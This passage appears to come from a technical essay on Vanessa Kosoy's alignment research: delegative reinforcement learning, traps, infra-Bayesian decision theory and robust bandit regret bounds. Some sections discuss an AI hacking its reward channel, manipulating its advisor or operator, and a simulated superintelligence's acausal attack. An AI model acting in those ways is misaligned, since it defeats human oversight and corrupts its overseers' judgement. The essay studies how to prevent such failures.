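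However, the bound is very weak for long lists of hypotheses. Doubling N requires a horizon 64 times longer to keep the same guarantee. For the roughly one million 20-bit programs, the horizon would have to exceed 10³⁶ steps before the bound ruled anything out, even ignoring the constant. Kosoy expected that other bounds were possible, such as ones based on the number of states and actions, and left them for future work.

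The theorem also depends on the word "never" in the definition of sanity: a sane advisor never enters a trap. The agent treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it at all, however rarely. If a real advisor blunders into a trap once in a billion steps, the advisor isn't sane, the theorem no longer applies, and the check no longer stops the agent from choosing the fatal action every time.

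### Learning what the advisor wants

In DRL the agent can see its reward. Kosoy had started with a harder case, in which the agent has to infer the reward from the advisor's behaviour. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, she proved that a patient agent can still obtain most of the achievable value, even with a countably infinite list of hypotheses. Over n steps the regret grows no faster than n^(2/3), compared with n^(3/4) for the 2019 DRL theorem.

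This required a stronger assumption about the advisor, who has to choose the best action more often than any other. A "soft maximizer", who chooses better options with higher probability, is good enough. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) instead assumed that the advisor is sane, but had to let the agent see the reward and limit the worlds to finite MDPs.

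The inverse version also allows for corrupt states, in which the advisor no longer gives reliable information, perhaps because the AI has manipulated the advisor. In DRL, a state is corrupt if the reward signal no longer matches what the designers intended. Kosoy points out that an agent may hack its own reward channel because it doesn't know which states are corrupt, even though this looks hostile. An advisor can teach it this, as long as the advisor's own actions don't lead to corruption.

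Watching somebody act reveals only the preferences they are able to satisfy. Kosoy's example is a person who refuses to bet $100 on winning a chess game against Garry Kasparov. An AI that could beat Kasparov can't tell whether the person was afraid of losing, didn't want the money or objected to chess. But people can often recognize a solution they couldn't have found. Kosoy therefore sketched another protocol in 2018, called Learning By Teaching, with two people: an advisor who gives advice and an operator who acts on it. The AI can choose among three modes at any moment:

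- Mode I: the advisor and the operator carry on without the AI.
- Mode II: the AI takes the advisor's place, and the operator decides what to do with its advice.
- Mode III: the AI takes the operator's place and acts directly.

Suppose the task is to match up the points of two networks so that all their connections coincide. The operator can't always do this, so an AI that only watches may never work out what the task is. In mode II, the AI can make several guesses about the task, offer an answer for each, and see which answer the operator accepts. Later it can do the task alone in mode III. Some advice might manipulate the operator, so the AI also has to learn from the advisor which advice is safe. Kosoy offered no theorem for this protocol, and it does not appear in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

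### Christiano's attack

Delegation was also Kosoy's answer to a danger that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had identified. In this scenario, a malign superintelligence somewhere in the multiverse, which Kosoy calls Mu, simulates almost exactly what an AI on Earth experiences. The AI can't tell whether it is on Earth or in the simulation, and under some conditions it finds the simulation more likely. Mu makes the simulated world diverge from Earth at some crucial moment. Because the AI expects this divergence, it does what Mu wants just beforehand, and if the AI is in fact on Earth, the damage is real. People call the attack "acausal" because Mu never needs to contact Earth.

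An AI that uses DRL would notice that the right action depends on which world it is in, and would delegate at that point. The advisor would behave like a person on Earth, so the AI could discard the Mu hypothesis.

A commenter thought this meant giving up on long-term predictions, because nobody can test them easily. Kosoy denied this, but agreed that traps make some uncertainties impossible to resolve by experiment. In those cases the AI has to rely on what it has learned from the advisor, which amounts to human judgement.

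The answer works only if the AI still gives the Earth hypothesis enough weight. In the 2019 algorithm, the safety check ignores any hypothesis that falls below the threshold η, so an attacker who made Earth seem unlikely enough would prevent the delegation. Kosoy wrote in 2018 that the attack might succeed if Mu could make its hypothesis overwhelmingly more likely. She suggested changing how the prior measures simplicity, for example by counting the AI's whole source code as a single unit, so that Earth would be much easier to locate in the universe. The attack later led her to formulate the problem of Cartesian privilege, and by 2023 she was seeking a solution in a physicalist model of the world.

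### What if the advisor doesn't understand?

Jessica Taylor, who invented the quantilization method that Kosoy later used, commented on the 2018 essay and questioned the assumption that an advisor can avoid every catastrophe and sometimes find the best action. She argued that to do this while working with a powerful AI, the advisor would need to understand much of the AI's model of the world.

Kosoy agreed that there was a problem. A person who acts sensibly when working alone may not do so when taking over someone else's work partway through. Even if the AI behaved exactly as the advisor would have, the advisor wouldn't know the reasoning behind the last hundred steps and might be unable to continue. She proposed that the advisor keep a "diary" of their reasoning. An AI imitating this advisor would keep a diary too, which the advisor could read before taking over.

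Taylor replied that this didn't cover an AI that is building a nuclear reactor with an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. Taylor added that if the AI first has to explain the reactor in the diary, this is just transparency under another name. Kosoy accepted that, because her point was that nobody would have to design the transparency separately. The advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation, so the AI wouldn't either. She planned to treat self-modification similarly, with the AI proposing changes to itself, explaining them in ordinary language and letting the advisor decide. She expected the explanations to be honest because the AI would choose them from among those the advisor might have written.

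This seems to shift the difficulty to the explanations. An advisor who knows little about reactors might accept a bad explanation that resembles a good one, and would then no longer be sane in Kosoy's sense. If the advisor accepts only what they fully understand, the assumption that they sometimes take the best action becomes doubtful for any plan beyond human understanding.

### How did humanity avoid traps?

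Kosoy asked how humanity as a whole had avoided traps without an advisor, a question that even a perfect advisor for the agent would leave open. Children explore safely because their parents know the dangers, and the parents learned from earlier generations. Evolution may have supplied some knowledge too.

Kosoy's tentative answer was that the world is favourable. A small group can't easily lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. Human history is then roughly like learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. She noted that this is a bad sign for humanity's chances of surviving AI.

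Taylor thought people obviously avoid disasters by thinking as well as by learning. Her examples were nuclear deterrence and the control of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nobody is born knowing how to deal with CFCs, and nobody could discover everything needed in one lifetime. Kosoy answered that by "learning" she meant only that the true environment is unknown at the start, which doesn't exclude thinking. She also found CFCs a weak counterexample, because no small group could have destroyed humanity with them and, as far as she knew, governments acted only once some damage was visible. She added that in billions of years no gene had arisen that destroyed all life. Taylor was not reassured, because most species have gone extinct and the death of 99% of humans would be a catastrophe even if the rest recovered.

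Kosoy then suggested a more precise assumption about a series of learners, each more powerful than the last, such as evolution, humanity and a small group of people. She assumed that the first learner rarely falls into traps, and that each later learner also rarely does, provided the one before it has explored for a while and it can use what that learner found. Under this assumption, each new layer of reality is safe to explore for somebody who has studied the earlier layers. Taylor objected that fully exploring the present layer would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy replied that she meant the opposite, since people already know enough to avoid such a war without trying one.

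Taylor found this interesting as research but didn't expect the assumption to hold in our world, so she would not consider an algorithm safe if it depended on it. Kosoy saw another difficulty in assuming that knowledge always arrives before the danger. The assumption applies to the agent's whole prior rather than to any particular world, and it may amount to little more than assuming that the prior is learnable.

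Taylor listed some features of physics that make traps avoidable. Kosoy thought several of them came down to the world being effectively reversible for humanity as long as nobody applies too much "optimization power". This may well describe the past, but it is less reassuring for AI safety because a superintelligent AI would apply far more optimization power than anyone before it.

A later theorem partly supports Taylor's warning that an agent guaranteed to be optimal would be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. DRL avoids this result because its guarantee covers only the worlds on its list, and only with an advisor's help. Kosoy's notion of learnability also depends on the total reward,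 whereas an agent that merely becomes optimal eventually may have lost most of that reward by then.

### Unfinished improvements

The 2018 essay contains a list of ways to improve the analysis of DRL. Few of them led to results.

| Wanted in 2018 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Infinite families of hypotheses, with a bound that depends on the family's "dimension" | Kosoy expected results soon, but the 2019 theorem needs a finite list |
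| Advisors who occasionally go wrong, and corruption that comes in degrees | an outline in 2021, described below |
| Advisors who need not be ready to take over at every step | nothing in the later plans |
| An account of what ε means if a better model could predict the advisor exactly | nothing in the later plans |
| Continuous or partly hidden states | the 2019 theorem needs finitely many visible states |
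| A formal analysis of the diary | nothing in the later plans |

An AI may act thousands of times a second, too fast for a person to stand by for each action. Treating a longer stretch of time as one big action would require a person less often, but Kosoy warned that the penalty in the regret bound would be exponential. Ten steps with two options each already make 1,024 possible sequences.

Nobody knows all the traps in the physical world, so it is more realistic to assume that advisors know what would be reckless given their own beliefs. Hidden states matter because the theory has to treat those beliefs as states to express this assumption, and a finite MDP describes them poorly.

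The 2019 paper proved a theorem for the simple case but delivered none of the six. Kosoy was to present it at a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2019). Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) have since taken up the same problem in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*. They proved that, in their setting, any algorithm that avoids catastrophe by asking for help also achieves sublinear regret in any MDP, including those with irreversible costs. They call this the first no-regret guarantee for general MDPs. Kosoy had already dropped the assumption that mistakes are reversible, but only for a finite list of candidate worlds.

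### Doing no worse than the user

In March 2021 Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle, a goal that doesn't require a flawless advisor. Under this principle, an AI should not make things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than if the user handled them alone. She argues that a user who has such an AI should be willing to run it, because by definition running it is at least as good as continuing to think about other designs.

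The formal version compares two values in each possible universe: what the user could expect alone, V(user), and what they could expect with the AI, V(AI). It requires that

the average of max(0, V(user) − V(AI)) ≤ δ

for some small δ, whatever rule decides when to stop and measure the result. The average runs over the AI's prior. Because of the maximum, a gain in one universe can't make up for a loss in another. Suppose there are two equally likely universes, and the AI gains 10 points in one and loses 2 in the other. It gains 4 on average but still has a shortfall of 1, which is too much if δ is 0.5.

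An AI that always delegates satisfies the principle trivially. To do better, Kosoy sketched Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The user is working on a task that will either succeed or fail, such as building a defence against malign AI. They keep reporting how likely they think they are to succeed or fail by various dates if they continue alone. The AI learns how the user tends to behave and sometimes takes over briefly, using Taylor's quantilization, which means choosing at random from the best fraction of the options instead of taking the very best one. The options are things the user might have done anyway, ranked by the prospects the user reports afterwards.

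A favorable report may be false, because the AI may have manipulated the user or someone may have hacked the input channel. Quantilization limits this risk. If the user acting alone would end up corrupted with probability c, and the AI chooses from the best fraction φ of what the user might do, the risk of corruption when the AI acts is at most c/φ. For example, if the user sees a 1% risk of failure in the next hour and the AI chooses from the best fifth, the risk is at most 5%.

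The timeline is needed because the AI is most useful for tasks the user would probably fail at. If the user expects a 90% chance of eventually failing, the same formula gives a meaningless limit of 450% for the whole task. But few people expect to fail within the next hour, so the AI can make a short manoeuvre, check that the user's prospects have improved, and then make another.

A reader worried that many small steps could add up to a plan of the AI's own. Kosoy replied that each manoeuvre aims only at the user's assessment when it ends, not at a distant goal. The reader accepted this but noted that the approach relies heavily on those assessments. Kosoy expected an AI of this kind to play chess much better than its user but worse than an unrestricted AI, so it might not be able to compete with a misaligned one. She later added that her first version was not entirely right and linked to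 a better one.

Each successive protocol required less of the human. Delegative inverse reinforcement learning needs a user whose most frequent action is the best one, DRL needs one who is sometimes right and never disastrous, and the 2021 scheme allows one who is occasionally disastrous. This fits her method of successive approximation. But the 2021 scheme requires more of the AI, which has to predict the results of a person's ideas better than that person can. One critic argued that an AI able to do this would need to invent new concepts, and that inventing them might itself produce dangerous goals.

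### Why delegation lost its central place

Of the eighteen directions of 2023, "expanding safety envelope" is the most similar to DRL. It starts from a policy that the designers know to be safe, or from at least one known safe action in every state the agent can reach by safe actions. By exploring these, the agent may discover that other actions are safe, which may lead it to still more. For example, a robot allowed to move only within one room could roll a ball down the stairs and learn something about stairs before going near them.

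This approach resembles the layer-by-layer exploration of 2018, with the safe first layer given in advance. The agent has nobody to ask later, so the guarantee is more modest. It compares the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe, whereas DRL compares it with the best policy of all. The approach doesn't help in the two-button room, where neither button is known to be safe. With a rich prior, the agent can also never be completely sure that a new action is safe, and Kosoy thinks that guaranteeing any sort of optimality for an agent that sometimes takes risks is probably intractable. She suggests aiming for a weaker guarantee that begins once the agent's beliefs are close to a case where safe discovery works.

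*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* neither mentions DRL by name nor gives a reason for moving away from it, so any explanation is an inference. Kosoy's other statements suggest one. She considers it an advantage of physicalist superimitation that the AI pursues goals in the world directly, with no need for humans to understand its plans and no limits on its methods. DRL does limit the AI's methods, because the AI may take only actions the advisor might take. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, Kosoy also says she expects a full superintelligence to be easier to align than an AI confined to a few narrow domains, whereas most people who favour restricted systems assume the reverse.

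She is also pessimistic about corrigibility, which means that an AI doesn't resist correction by its designers. She considers it an unnatural concept and therefore hard to formalize, though she thinks weak versions such as the Hippocratic principle might be feasible. The lack of progress on the 2018 list and the rise of metacognitive agents as another approach to traps may also have played a part. She probably didn't come to think traps mattered less, since in 2023 she still thought the designers of a superimitating AI might have to adjust its prior to deal with them, possibly making it less capable.

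## How can an agent learn a world more complex than any of its hypotheses?

The delegation theorem guarantees an agent's protection only if the true world is among its hypotheses. Irreflexivity rules this out for a real agent, whose hypotheses must all be simpler than the agent itself. By 2023 Kosoy was treating irreflexivity as part of the wider problem of nonrealizability.

An agent that has no correct hypothesis cannot always rely on the closest one. An introduction from Kosoy's group, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), describes an agent that believes it is watching tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails in fact alternate, the estimate settles near 50%, which is tolerable. But the agent never gets close to learning a very simple rule in which each run is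 twice as long as the last: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the run of four heads, it gives another head a probability of 67%, and eight tails follow. After 31 tosses, its estimate is back at 67%, and 32 tails follow.

A good regret bound over a broad class of hypotheses doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour outside that class either. David Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, constructs an agent that predicts bits and has learned every sequence a finite-state machine can produce. He then changes its policy so that, if the bits so far have exactly marked the square-free numbers (those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any larger square), the agent predicts the opposite of the bit that would continue the pattern. No finite-state machine is likely to keep up this sequence for long, so the change adds almost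 no regret under any hypothesis. In a world that does produce the sequence, the agent gets every bit wrong. Matolcsi admits that this counterexample is contrived.

A reader of the 2025 introduction questioned the starting point, since an agent can sometimes learn a rule it can't compute. In the reader's example, an unknown function assigns a number to every network, either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But the agent can find out which function it is with one question, by asking about a network in which every point is linked to every other. The first function gives the number of points and the second gives 1. Kosoy accepted the example but thought such cases too contrived to matter. She finds it extremely implausible that a class of hypotheses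 could be possible to write down, feasible to learn, and still contain an exact description of the universe.

### Incomplete models

Kosoy's solution is to let a hypothesis leave things open. "Every second bit is 0" may be true of a sequence whose other bits nobody can predict. In the 2018 essay, an incomplete model Φ is a nonempty convex set of environments, namely all those that fit the partial description. (Convex means that if two environments are in the set, so is any random mixture of them.) The value of a policy π is what it can guarantee across the set:

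V(π, Φ) = min over μ in Φ of V(π, μ)

A collection of incomplete models is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor γ, such that for every Φ in the collection

max over π of V_γ(π, Φ) − V_γ(π_γ, Φ) → 0 as γ → 1

where V_γ is the discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If every Φ contains a single environment, this is the ordinary definition of learnability. Kosoy had already used incomplete models in a 2017 paper, but only for forecasting, where the agent doesn't act.

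People in the field imagine an opponent called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and wants the agent to do badly, but has to obey a law. As Matolcsi explains in *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, the agent's hypotheses are about this law, and the agent has to find out which law Murphy obeys.

For example, suppose the agent guesses one bit at a time and scores a point for each correct guess. Law A requires every bit in an even position to be 0 and leaves the odd positions free. The best plan under law A is to guess 0 at even positions and toss a fair coin at odd ones. Murphy can't foresee the coin, so this plan guarantees an average of 75% correct guesses. Law B instead requires every bit in an odd position to be 0 and leaves the even positions free.

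An agent that doesn't know which law holds can act on law B until a 1 appears in an odd position, then switch to law A. If law A is true, then before that 1 the agent earns a full point at each odd position, where law A guarantees only half a point, and half a point at each even position, where law A guarantees a full point. These gains and losses cancel out. The agent loses half a point on the bit that refutes law B, and after that it follows the best plan for law A. Its regret is therefore never more than half a point, however long the sequence is, even if no computer program could generate the odd bits.

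If all the odd bits in this example happen to be 0 as well, the agent never abandons law B. It keeps tossing a coin at even positions and gets half of them wrong, although every even bit is 0. The guarantee covers the agent's total score, not whether it learns any particular pattern. Matolcsi proved a similar result but was only moderately satisfied with it, because he would have liked the agent to learn the predictable bits themselves. Kosoy replied that it matters how well the agent achieves its goals overall, and that a wrong guess might make other bits easier to guess. Her reply seems right as a point about goals, but the agent in this example could have scored 100% if its hypotheses had included one in which all the bits are 0. An incomplete model helps the agent cope with what it can't describe, but the agent still needs hypotheses that are specific enough to be useful.

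In 2018 Kosoy also hoped that incomplete models would justify the small MDPs common in learning theory. The physical world has far more than a few thousand states, but a theorist can group them into a few thousand cells and let Murphy choose the exact state within each cell. The result is a finite game that describes the world correctly but incompletely.

### Infradistributions and how to update them

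In 2020 Kosoy and Appel developed this proposal into infra-Bayesianism, which the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) introduced as a modification of Bayesian decision theory. In a second AXRP interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said the main ingredient came from imprecise probability, a theory used mostly by decision theorists and economists. Its basic object is the credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief.

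Credal sets are easy to define but difficult to update. The obvious method is to update every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. An example based on Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows how this goes wrong. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball. If it is yellow, the player wins $1. Otherwise, the player must bet on red or black and wins $1 if correct.

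Before the draw, a plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, which has a worst-case chance of 30 in 90. A plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a chance of exactly 60 in 90, so the player plans to bet on black. The player then learns that the ball isn't yellow. A bet on black now has a worst case of 0, because the urn may hold no black balls, while a bet on red wins at least a third of the time. The player switches to red and abandons the better plan, although nothing unexpected has happened.

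A dynamically consistent update rule never produces such a reversal. The plan that was best at the start is still best after any observation the player allowed for. To achieve this, Kosoy and Appel replaced credal sets with infradistributions. An infradistribution is a set of pairs (m, b), where b is a constant and m assigns weights to outcomes like a probability distribution, except that the weights need not add up to 1. The expected value of a reward f is the smallest value of m(f) + b over the pairs in the set, where m(f) is the sum of the rewards multiplied by their weights. After an observation, the agent deletes from m the outcomes that the observation ruled out, adds to b the reward its plan would have earned in those outcomes, and then rescales the set.

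Suppose the urn has y yellow balls. After the player learns that the ball isn't yellow, the constant is y/90. Betting on black is worth (60 − y)/90 + y/90, which is 60/90 whatever y is. Betting on red is worth 30/90 + y/90, which may be as little as 30/90, so the player still prefers black. If yellow had paid nothing, the constant would be 0 and the player would prefer red both before and after the draw. The right update therefore depends on what the bets would have paid in cases that didn't occur. This is what adamShimi (2021) means in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* by an update that doesn't throw away useful information.

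*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule. Kosoy and Appel expressed it in a different mathematical language. In that language, one can describe an infradistribution as either a convex set or a concave function of the reward, and translate between the two.

The constant b was already present in the 2018 essay, in what Kosoy called fuzzy models. Each environment μ has a degree of membership φ(μ) between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy π is the minimum of V(π, μ) + 1 − φ(μ) over all environments. The term 1 − φ(μ) penalizes Murphy for choosing an environment that only partly belongs to the model. This makes the framework more flexible. For example, if a theorist sets φ(μ) to the reward that some fixed policy would earn in μ, then learning the model means doing at least as well as that policy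 in every environment.

### Newcomb's problem

Kosoy forecast in 2018 that the agenda would leave decision theory "mostly solved (or dissolved)", and Newcomb's problem was the first test of that forecast. In this example, the large sum in the closed box is $1,000,000 and the small, visible sum is $1,000.

In the infra-Bayesian version, Murphy decides whether the closed box is full, but the law requires the prediction to be right. Kosoy and Appel first enforced this with a device called Nirvana, which gives the player an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong, so Murphy never lets that happen. The player therefore gets $1,000,000 for taking only the closed box, which Murphy has to fill, and $1,000 for taking both, because Murphy then has to leave the closed box empty. Taking one box has the better worst case. In a later version, the weight m drops to zero wherever the prediction is wrong,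 so no infinite reward is necessary.

A critic thought the device only restated what the theorist had assumed, since crossing out the wrong predictions by hand would give the same result. Kosoy answered that the interesting question is what an agent can learn. A player who doesn't know the rules can include this law among other hypotheses, play repeatedly, and learn that it holds. An ordinary reinforcement learner also manages this in the original puzzle, but it fails in other games with a predictor.

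One such game is counterfactual mugging. The predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the player for $100. On tails, it pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on heads. A player who always pays gains $4,950 per round on average. An ordinary learner notices only that each payment costs $100 and brings nothing in return, so it stops paying. According to Kosoy, an infra-Bayesian agent provably converges to the best reward in repeated games of this kind as long as they are pseudocausal. Roughly, a game is pseudocausal if the world can depend on what the agent would do in a situation only when that situation has some chance of occurring.

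Some puzzles violate this condition. In one variant of Newcomb's problem both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the player to leave the small sum after seeing the large box full. If the large box is empty, nobody finds out what the player would have done with a full one. An empty box never contradicts the law, so Murphy can always choose it, and the infra-Bayesian player can't count on the million. Kosoy was inclined to think that a theory shouldn't demand success here. A learner has to discard a hypothesis once it sees something the hypothesis rules out, and it can't go on acting for that hypothesis's sake. The critic expected more of a learning agent. Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem stood in the way but had not proved one. (She later noted that physicalist agents need a somewhat different condition.)

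The 2018 forecast therefore came partly true. Incomplete models handled a large class of puzzles without the work on value learning and self-modification that Kosoy had expected to need. She dismissed the remaining puzzles as unfair, which is a reasonable judgement about learning agents but not a theorem. Convergence alone is also a weak result because, as Kosoy pointed out, an agent could converge by blindly trying one policy after another. When she discussed this in 2023, nobody had an algorithm with a good regret bound for the class of worlds that counterfactual mugging requires.

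### The first regret bounds

The simplest setting for a regret bound is a bandit. In each round the agent chooses one of several actions, called arms, and sees an outcome. The environment has no state that carries over to the next round. With K arms and T rounds, the best possible regret in the ordinary case is proportional to √(K·T). If there are infinitely many arms, a useful bound requires an assumption about how rewards vary between arms, such as that the expected reward is a linear function of the arm's features.

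Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gave each arm a credal set instead of a single distribution. In every round, an adversary called Murphy may use the whole history to pick any distribution from the set. The agent knows the possible assignments of credal sets to arms but not which one is true. Regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of what the best arm guarantees under the true assignment.

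Her main theorem covers a linear case. Each hypothesis is a point z in a space of Z dimensions, and it restricts the distribution of outcomes by a set of W equations, which are linear in both z and the distribution. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

Z² · (1/s + 1) · R · √(W·T)

The number s, between 0 and 1, measures the angle at which the surface defined by the equations meets the boundary of the set of all distributions. If the angle is small, s is close to 0 and the bound becomes useless. R measures how well conditioned the equations are. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound, so the theorem applies even when that number is enormous.

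In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended the setting and reduced Z² to Z, so doubling the dimension now doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it. They also renamed imprecise bandits "robust" bandits. An action can be a complete policy for an episode, and the outcome can be everything that happens in the episode, so the theory also covers episodic reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a household robot. Ordinary probabilities describe its own movements fairly well, but describing people's behaviour requires a set of distributions, and that behaviour may change in response to what the robot has done.

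For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret after T episodes is at most

H · √(S³·A·T)

again up to constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound, from research on games with several learners, grew in proportion to T^(2/3). The improvement takes a long time to appear, however. With 10 states and 2 actions, and with both bounds on the same scale of reward, the new one becomes smaller only after about 20 million episodes, because it depends so heavily on S.

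These bounds compare the agent's reward with the reward the true law guarantees. Theorists who study adversarial environments usually compare it with the reward from the best fixed choice in hindsight, but for some robust MDPs that kind of regret grows exponentially with episode length. Using the guarantee as a more modest benchmark avoids this problem, and the agent can still do well. If the world is less adversarial than Murphy, several laws may be true of it at once, and the agent's average reward will approach or exceed the best of their guarantees.

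The theorem has two serious limits. The episodes reset the world, so there are no traps. And the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

### How hard is a class of worlds to learn?

One of Kosoy's research directions in 2023 was to find a standard measure of how hard a class of worlds is to learn. Appel and Kosoy adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure from outside the agenda. Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade and colleagues had proposed it in 2021, and Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han refined it in 2023.

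The idea behind the coefficient is that in every round an agent should either do well or learn something. Let M̄ be the agent's current estimate of how the world responds to actions, and let p be the probabilities with which it chooses its next action. Some hypotheses predict almost the same observations as M̄ under p, so acting according to p won't tell them apart. The coefficient is the regret the agent risks under those hypotheses if it chooses p as well as possible:

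dec(ε) = min over p of max over M of [best reward under M − average reward of p under M]

The maximum covers only hypotheses M whose predictions differ from those of M̄ by at most ε², on average over p. The difference is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. An agent can detect smaller differences in a longer run, so ε shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

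For example, in one version of the password game, the agent types a complete password each round and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. Let M̄ be the estimate that no password works. With N possible passwords, the agent must type at least one of them with probability at most 1/N. The hypothesis that this password is correct differs from M̄ by at most 1/N on average, but if it is true, the agent misses at least 1 − 1/N in expected reward. For a 20-bit password, the coefficient therefore stays close to 1 until ε² falls below about one in a million, which takes about a million rounds. For a class that is easier to learn, the coefficient falls steadily with ε.

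In the ordinary setting, the coefficient gives upper and lower bounds on regret that nearly match. Appel and Kosoy had to change it in three ways for hypotheses that are sets:

- The distance became one-sided. A hypothesis counts as close to the estimate if it permits nearly everything the estimate permits, even if it permits much more.
- The agent's own reward is now what the estimate predicts. The worst case under the hypothesis would be the wrong figure, because the real world may be kinder.
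- The cutoff became gradual. A hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, with half its regret.

The algorithm also needs a source of estimates, and Appel and Kosoy designed one that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts contradict it. Another bettor profits if the forecasts of reward are too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can profit forever from a fixed total, so the forecasts can't stay wrong or too optimistic for long. With a million hypotheses, the accumulated squared error stays below about 19 with 99% probability, however long the algorithm runs.

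Their upper and lower bounds on regret are far apart. If the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the lower bound grows like √T and the upper bound like T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these are 1,000 and about 32,000. The bounds do show when an agent can keep regret growing no faster than T^p for some p < 1. It can if it estimates well enough and the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

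### Computing time

The newest result, from *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), is a learner that runs in polynomial time and has a regret of about √T, the best possible rate. It works when the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations linking an arm to its average outcome.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen so far. It plays the arm with the best guaranteed reward according to the ellipsoid. If the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements is at most roughly proportional to the logarithm of T.

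In the first version, the learner played each arm for a block of n rounds, because an average over n noisy outcomes has an error of about 1/√n. The few blocks that led to an enlargement could each add n to the regret, and the others about √n each, for a total of roughly n + T/√n over T rounds. The best choice of n gives a regret of T^(2/3). The better version ends a block as soon as the outcomes are far enough from the ellipsoid. Over a million rounds, this cuts the bound from about 10,000 to about 1,000. The two researchers had proved most of the earlier bound and the hardness results themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement by working from their notes.

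According to those hardness results, small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite number of outcomes. Another is to let the arms form a general polytope (a solid with flat faces). In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. The simplex result is discouraging because most people would start with a finite list of outcomes. Efficient infra-Bayesian learning is possible, but it apparently needs more structure than linearity.

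In 2023 Kosoy had listed four follow-ups to the work on imprecise bandits. Researchers have since made progress on three of them.

| Follow-up listed in 2023 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extend the results to full reinforcement learning | done for worlds that reset after each episode and have few states |
| Find an infra-Bayesian version of the "eluder dimension", an existing measure of difficulty | Appel and Kosoy adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which has a similar purpose |
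| Analyse the computing time | efficient in one special case, NP-hard in several neighbouring ones |
| Allow general infradistributions in place of credal sets | neither paper covers them |

The last row means that the regret bounds do not yet use the part of the theory that made consistent updating possible. They don't need it because nothing carries over from one round to the next, but a theory of agents that live a single continuous life would need it.

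### Is worst-case choice too pessimistic?

Readers have objected from the beginning that the worst case may have little to do with what is likely. One of them remarked that in the worst case he would have a stroke within seconds, and that nobody should choose policies by how they do in that event. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent still has a prior over many hypotheses. If hypothesis Φ has weight ζ(Φ), the agent maximises

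Σ ζ(Φ) · V(π, Φ), summed over all hypotheses Φ

so it takes the worst case only within each hypothesis. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is true. In her view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot know.

A hypothesis under which a meteor destroys everything has no effect on the agent's choice of policy if all policies do equally badly under it. A critic worried that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, would still be worth a little, and that the agent would devote itself to those. The reply was that these small differences count for less than the larger ones under other hypotheses. This works if the meteor is a separate hypothesis with its own weight. But if every hypothesis the agent considers allows the meteor to strike, Murphy will make it strike, and the agent will plan for nothing else.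 The objection therefore has some force against an agent with badly chosen hypotheses.

The 2025 introduction uses a betting game to argue for pessimism. Omega, a powerful predictor, knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions and can foresee how its opponents will answer. It asks one of the questions and offers a bet that wins $1.10 if the opponent answers correctly and loses $1 otherwise. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, gives each answer a probability of 50% and assumes that his bet doesn't influence the truth, so the bet looks favourable. But Omega picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, so he wins only if he is right about both. That happens a quarter of the time, and he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. Her credal set includes the possibility that it always picks a question she will get wrong if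 there is one, so she declines to bet. Bob could protect himself by dropping the assumption that his bet doesn't influence the truth, but then he would have to believe in a strange connection between the two.

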